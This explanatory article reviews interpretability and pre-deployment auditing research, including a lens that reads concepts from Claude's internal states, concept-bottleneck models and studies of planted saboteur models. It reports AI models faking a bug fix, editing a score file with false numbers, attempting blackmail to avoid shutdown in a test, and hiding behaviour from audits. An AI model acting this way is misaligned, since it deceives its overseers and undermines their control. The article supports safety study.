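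There are more words than dimensions, so sums of the words' directions could reproduce practically any state. The researchers therefore allow only a few directions at a time, typically no more than 25, with positive weights. The states that such sums can produce make up the "J-space". No such sum accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in Claude's internal states.

### A small part with a large effect

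The J-space accounts for little of the variance in Claude's internal state, but variance does not measure importance. To test the J-space's importance, the researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

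Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step like this, swapping that step produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answers, which is evidence that the "spider" swap didn't work merely because the representation of "spider" contained a trace of "8".

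The researchers also tested whether the rest of the state could have the same effect. They built a representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically held 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping that part alone changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent of trials, which fell to 6 percent when the researchers prevented the remainder from affecting the J-space.

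In a similar test, researchers asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. The J-space part of a concept held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping that part put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when the rest of the concept was swapped. This result is less surprising than those on intermediate steps, because the researchers had chosen the J-lens directions for their effect on words. The results on intermediate steps are stronger evidence that the J-space matters for reasoning. Still, about 30 percent of those swaps failed in the larger models, so the lens doesn't capture every intermediate step in a usable form. It also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

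### What runs outside the J-space

In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence.

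In one experiment, Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties had no effect. The information about line length must therefore exist elsewhere in the state, in a form that the swap doesn't touch. When asked how long a line was, Claude normally answered 46. This time the number appeared in the J-space, and the same swap changed the answer to 65.

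The researchers then removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero. Scores for classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Anthropic's own summary says that Claude "still interacted normally" without its J-space. (An outside article, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model.)

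The line-breaking experiment shows that the same quantity can guide behaviour without appearing in the J-space. According to the paper, a misaligned behaviour that the model had practised enough might also bypass it. An auditor therefore can't assume that the J-space contains everything important and the rest is grammar.

### Reading the lens during an audit

The researchers applied the lens to several transcripts from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model had to find a bug in a large codebase, failed, and decided to insert a bug and claim to have found it. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed its plan, and "fake" before the model had written anything about deception. In another, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false numbers.

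An earlier case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the developer's published report on the model's abilities and risks. An auditor gave the model invented search results about Anthropic closing its interpretability team. The model ignored them and made up other news about interpretability. The reason would be hard to tell from the output alone, but the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, which suggests that it had taken them for an attempt to manipulate it.

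The words in these cases fit what happened, but we can't judge from a few striking transcripts how often the same words appear when nothing is wrong. An experiment with Sonnet 4.5 provides better evidence. The researchers used a well-known test in which a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In 180 runs, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the situation was a test 71 percent of the time and never attempted blackmail. When the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", it wrote this in 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

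An audit that relied on the model's ordinary behaviour would have missed a tendency that appears when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. In most of the altered runs, though, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

The lens also gave a clear result on the model from Marks and colleagues. It showed the words "reward" and "bias" near the start of the model's answers, even to "What is 17 times 23?", and never showed them in a comparison model without the planted objective. But the researchers already knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't would have to notice that these words were out of place among ordinary ones like "chat" and "assistant".

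A second planted problem shows that the choice of prompts matters. This model had learned to cheat at programming tasks, and the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" when the model began to answer ordinary programming requests. The lens showed no such signal on other kinds of prompts, so an auditor who tested only conversation would have found nothing.

Those words appeared even before the model had practiced cheating, when it had only read documents that described cheating. The signal may therefore partly reflect what the model has read rather than what it is about to do.

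### Building the summary into the model

Developers can make a model calculate its outputs from a summary instead of looking for one after training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They used an automated system to label over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 named concepts. They then inserted a layer of concepts between the main network and the final step that scores possible words.

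The contributions in this layer add up, so a word's score splits exactly into a part from each concept and a part from everything else. A fixed list of concepts can't cover everything in a text, so models of this type usually have an unnamed channel for the rest. Madsen and colleagues report that as they used more computation for training, a larger share of the prediction passed through the concepts.

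The part of the internal state that a summary leaves unnamed can decide an answer even when it is small. Suppose the named concepts contribute 5.0 to the score for "yes" and 4.8 to the score for "no", while the unnamed part contributes 0.1 and 0.5. The named concepts account for more than 90 percent of both scores, and on their own they would make the model answer "yes". But the totals are 5.1 and 5.3, so the model answers "no". To rule this out for a particular answer, an auditor would have to check whether the answer stays the same without the unnamed part.

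The concept layer also comes after the main network has processed the text, so the exact sum shows how the concepts led to a word but not how the network arrived at those concepts. For example, an auditor might learn from the sum that "legal advice" contributed strongly to an answer, but not what made the network activate that concept.

The approach seems to add less overhead and reduce performance less than one might expect. The concept layer accounts for 4 percent of Steerling-8B's parameters. On average, the model's benchmark results were within about 10 percent of those of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Eight billion parameters is small, however, and the prediction that the overhead and performance loss will stay low in much larger models is an extrapolation.

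### Rare behaviour in the discarded part

Of these summaries, autoencoders favour whatever reduces the average reconstruction error, the J-lens favours what the model could put into words, and Steerling's layer favours concepts that somebody has named. A dangerous behaviour may fit none of these descriptions. If it is rare, it barely affects the average error, and a model that learned it through long practice may not represent it in words.

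This argument is hard to refute, because evidence from the retained part can't show what the discarded part does. A worst-case proof could settle the matter, but researchers have such proofs only for very small networks or very narrow claims.

The usual reply is that an audit doesn't rest on one summary. Suppose tests of a model's outputs find 50 percent of hidden problems and a method based on internal states finds 30 percent. If the two miss problems independently, together they find 65 percent, so the internal method is worth using even though it misses most problems by itself. It can also help auditors decide which of several explanations for a strange output is correct, even when it finds nothing new.

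The weak point in this reply is its assumption that the internal method finds problems independently. If the method finds only problems that are easy to find anyway, the total stays at 50 percent. AuditBench gives some reason to worry about this. On the models that had learned from example conversations and been penalised for confessing, no additional tool of any kind improved the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 tools made it worse. The methods tended to fail on the same models, the ones that concealed their behaviour best.

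I think the reply still justifies using partial summaries, because a clue that leads to a confirmed problem is valuable regardless of what the summary left out. But it doesn't justify treating the absence of a clue as strong evidence of safety.

### What planted problems can't tell an auditor

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing process on five models, three trained to sabotage the company and two harmless. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model.

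Even if those three were a random sample of possible saboteurs, we could infer little about the detection rate from the result. A process that catches only 37 percent of saboteurs would catch three out of three about one time in 20. They weren't a random sample, because the researchers hadn't trained them to hide what they were doing, and a model that tried to hide it might be much harder to catch.

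Testing more models with planted behaviours would reduce the first uncertainty but not the second. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal state. A problem that developed gradually during ordinary training might spread more widely and leave no such trace. Their success rates also come from a generous test, in which the agent could make ten guesses and a classifier that knew the answer checked whether any was right. In a real audit nobody knows the answer, so auditors would have to investigate all ten guesses.

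This uncertainty matters when an audit finds nothing. Suppose auditors believe beforehand that a model has a 10 percent chance of a hidden problem, and their audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 5 percent if the audit finds half of all problems, but only to about 8 percent if it finds one in five. Average success rates in AuditBench ranged from 51 percent on the easiest type of model to 22 percent on the hardest, and nobody knows which type a model with a real problem would resemble.
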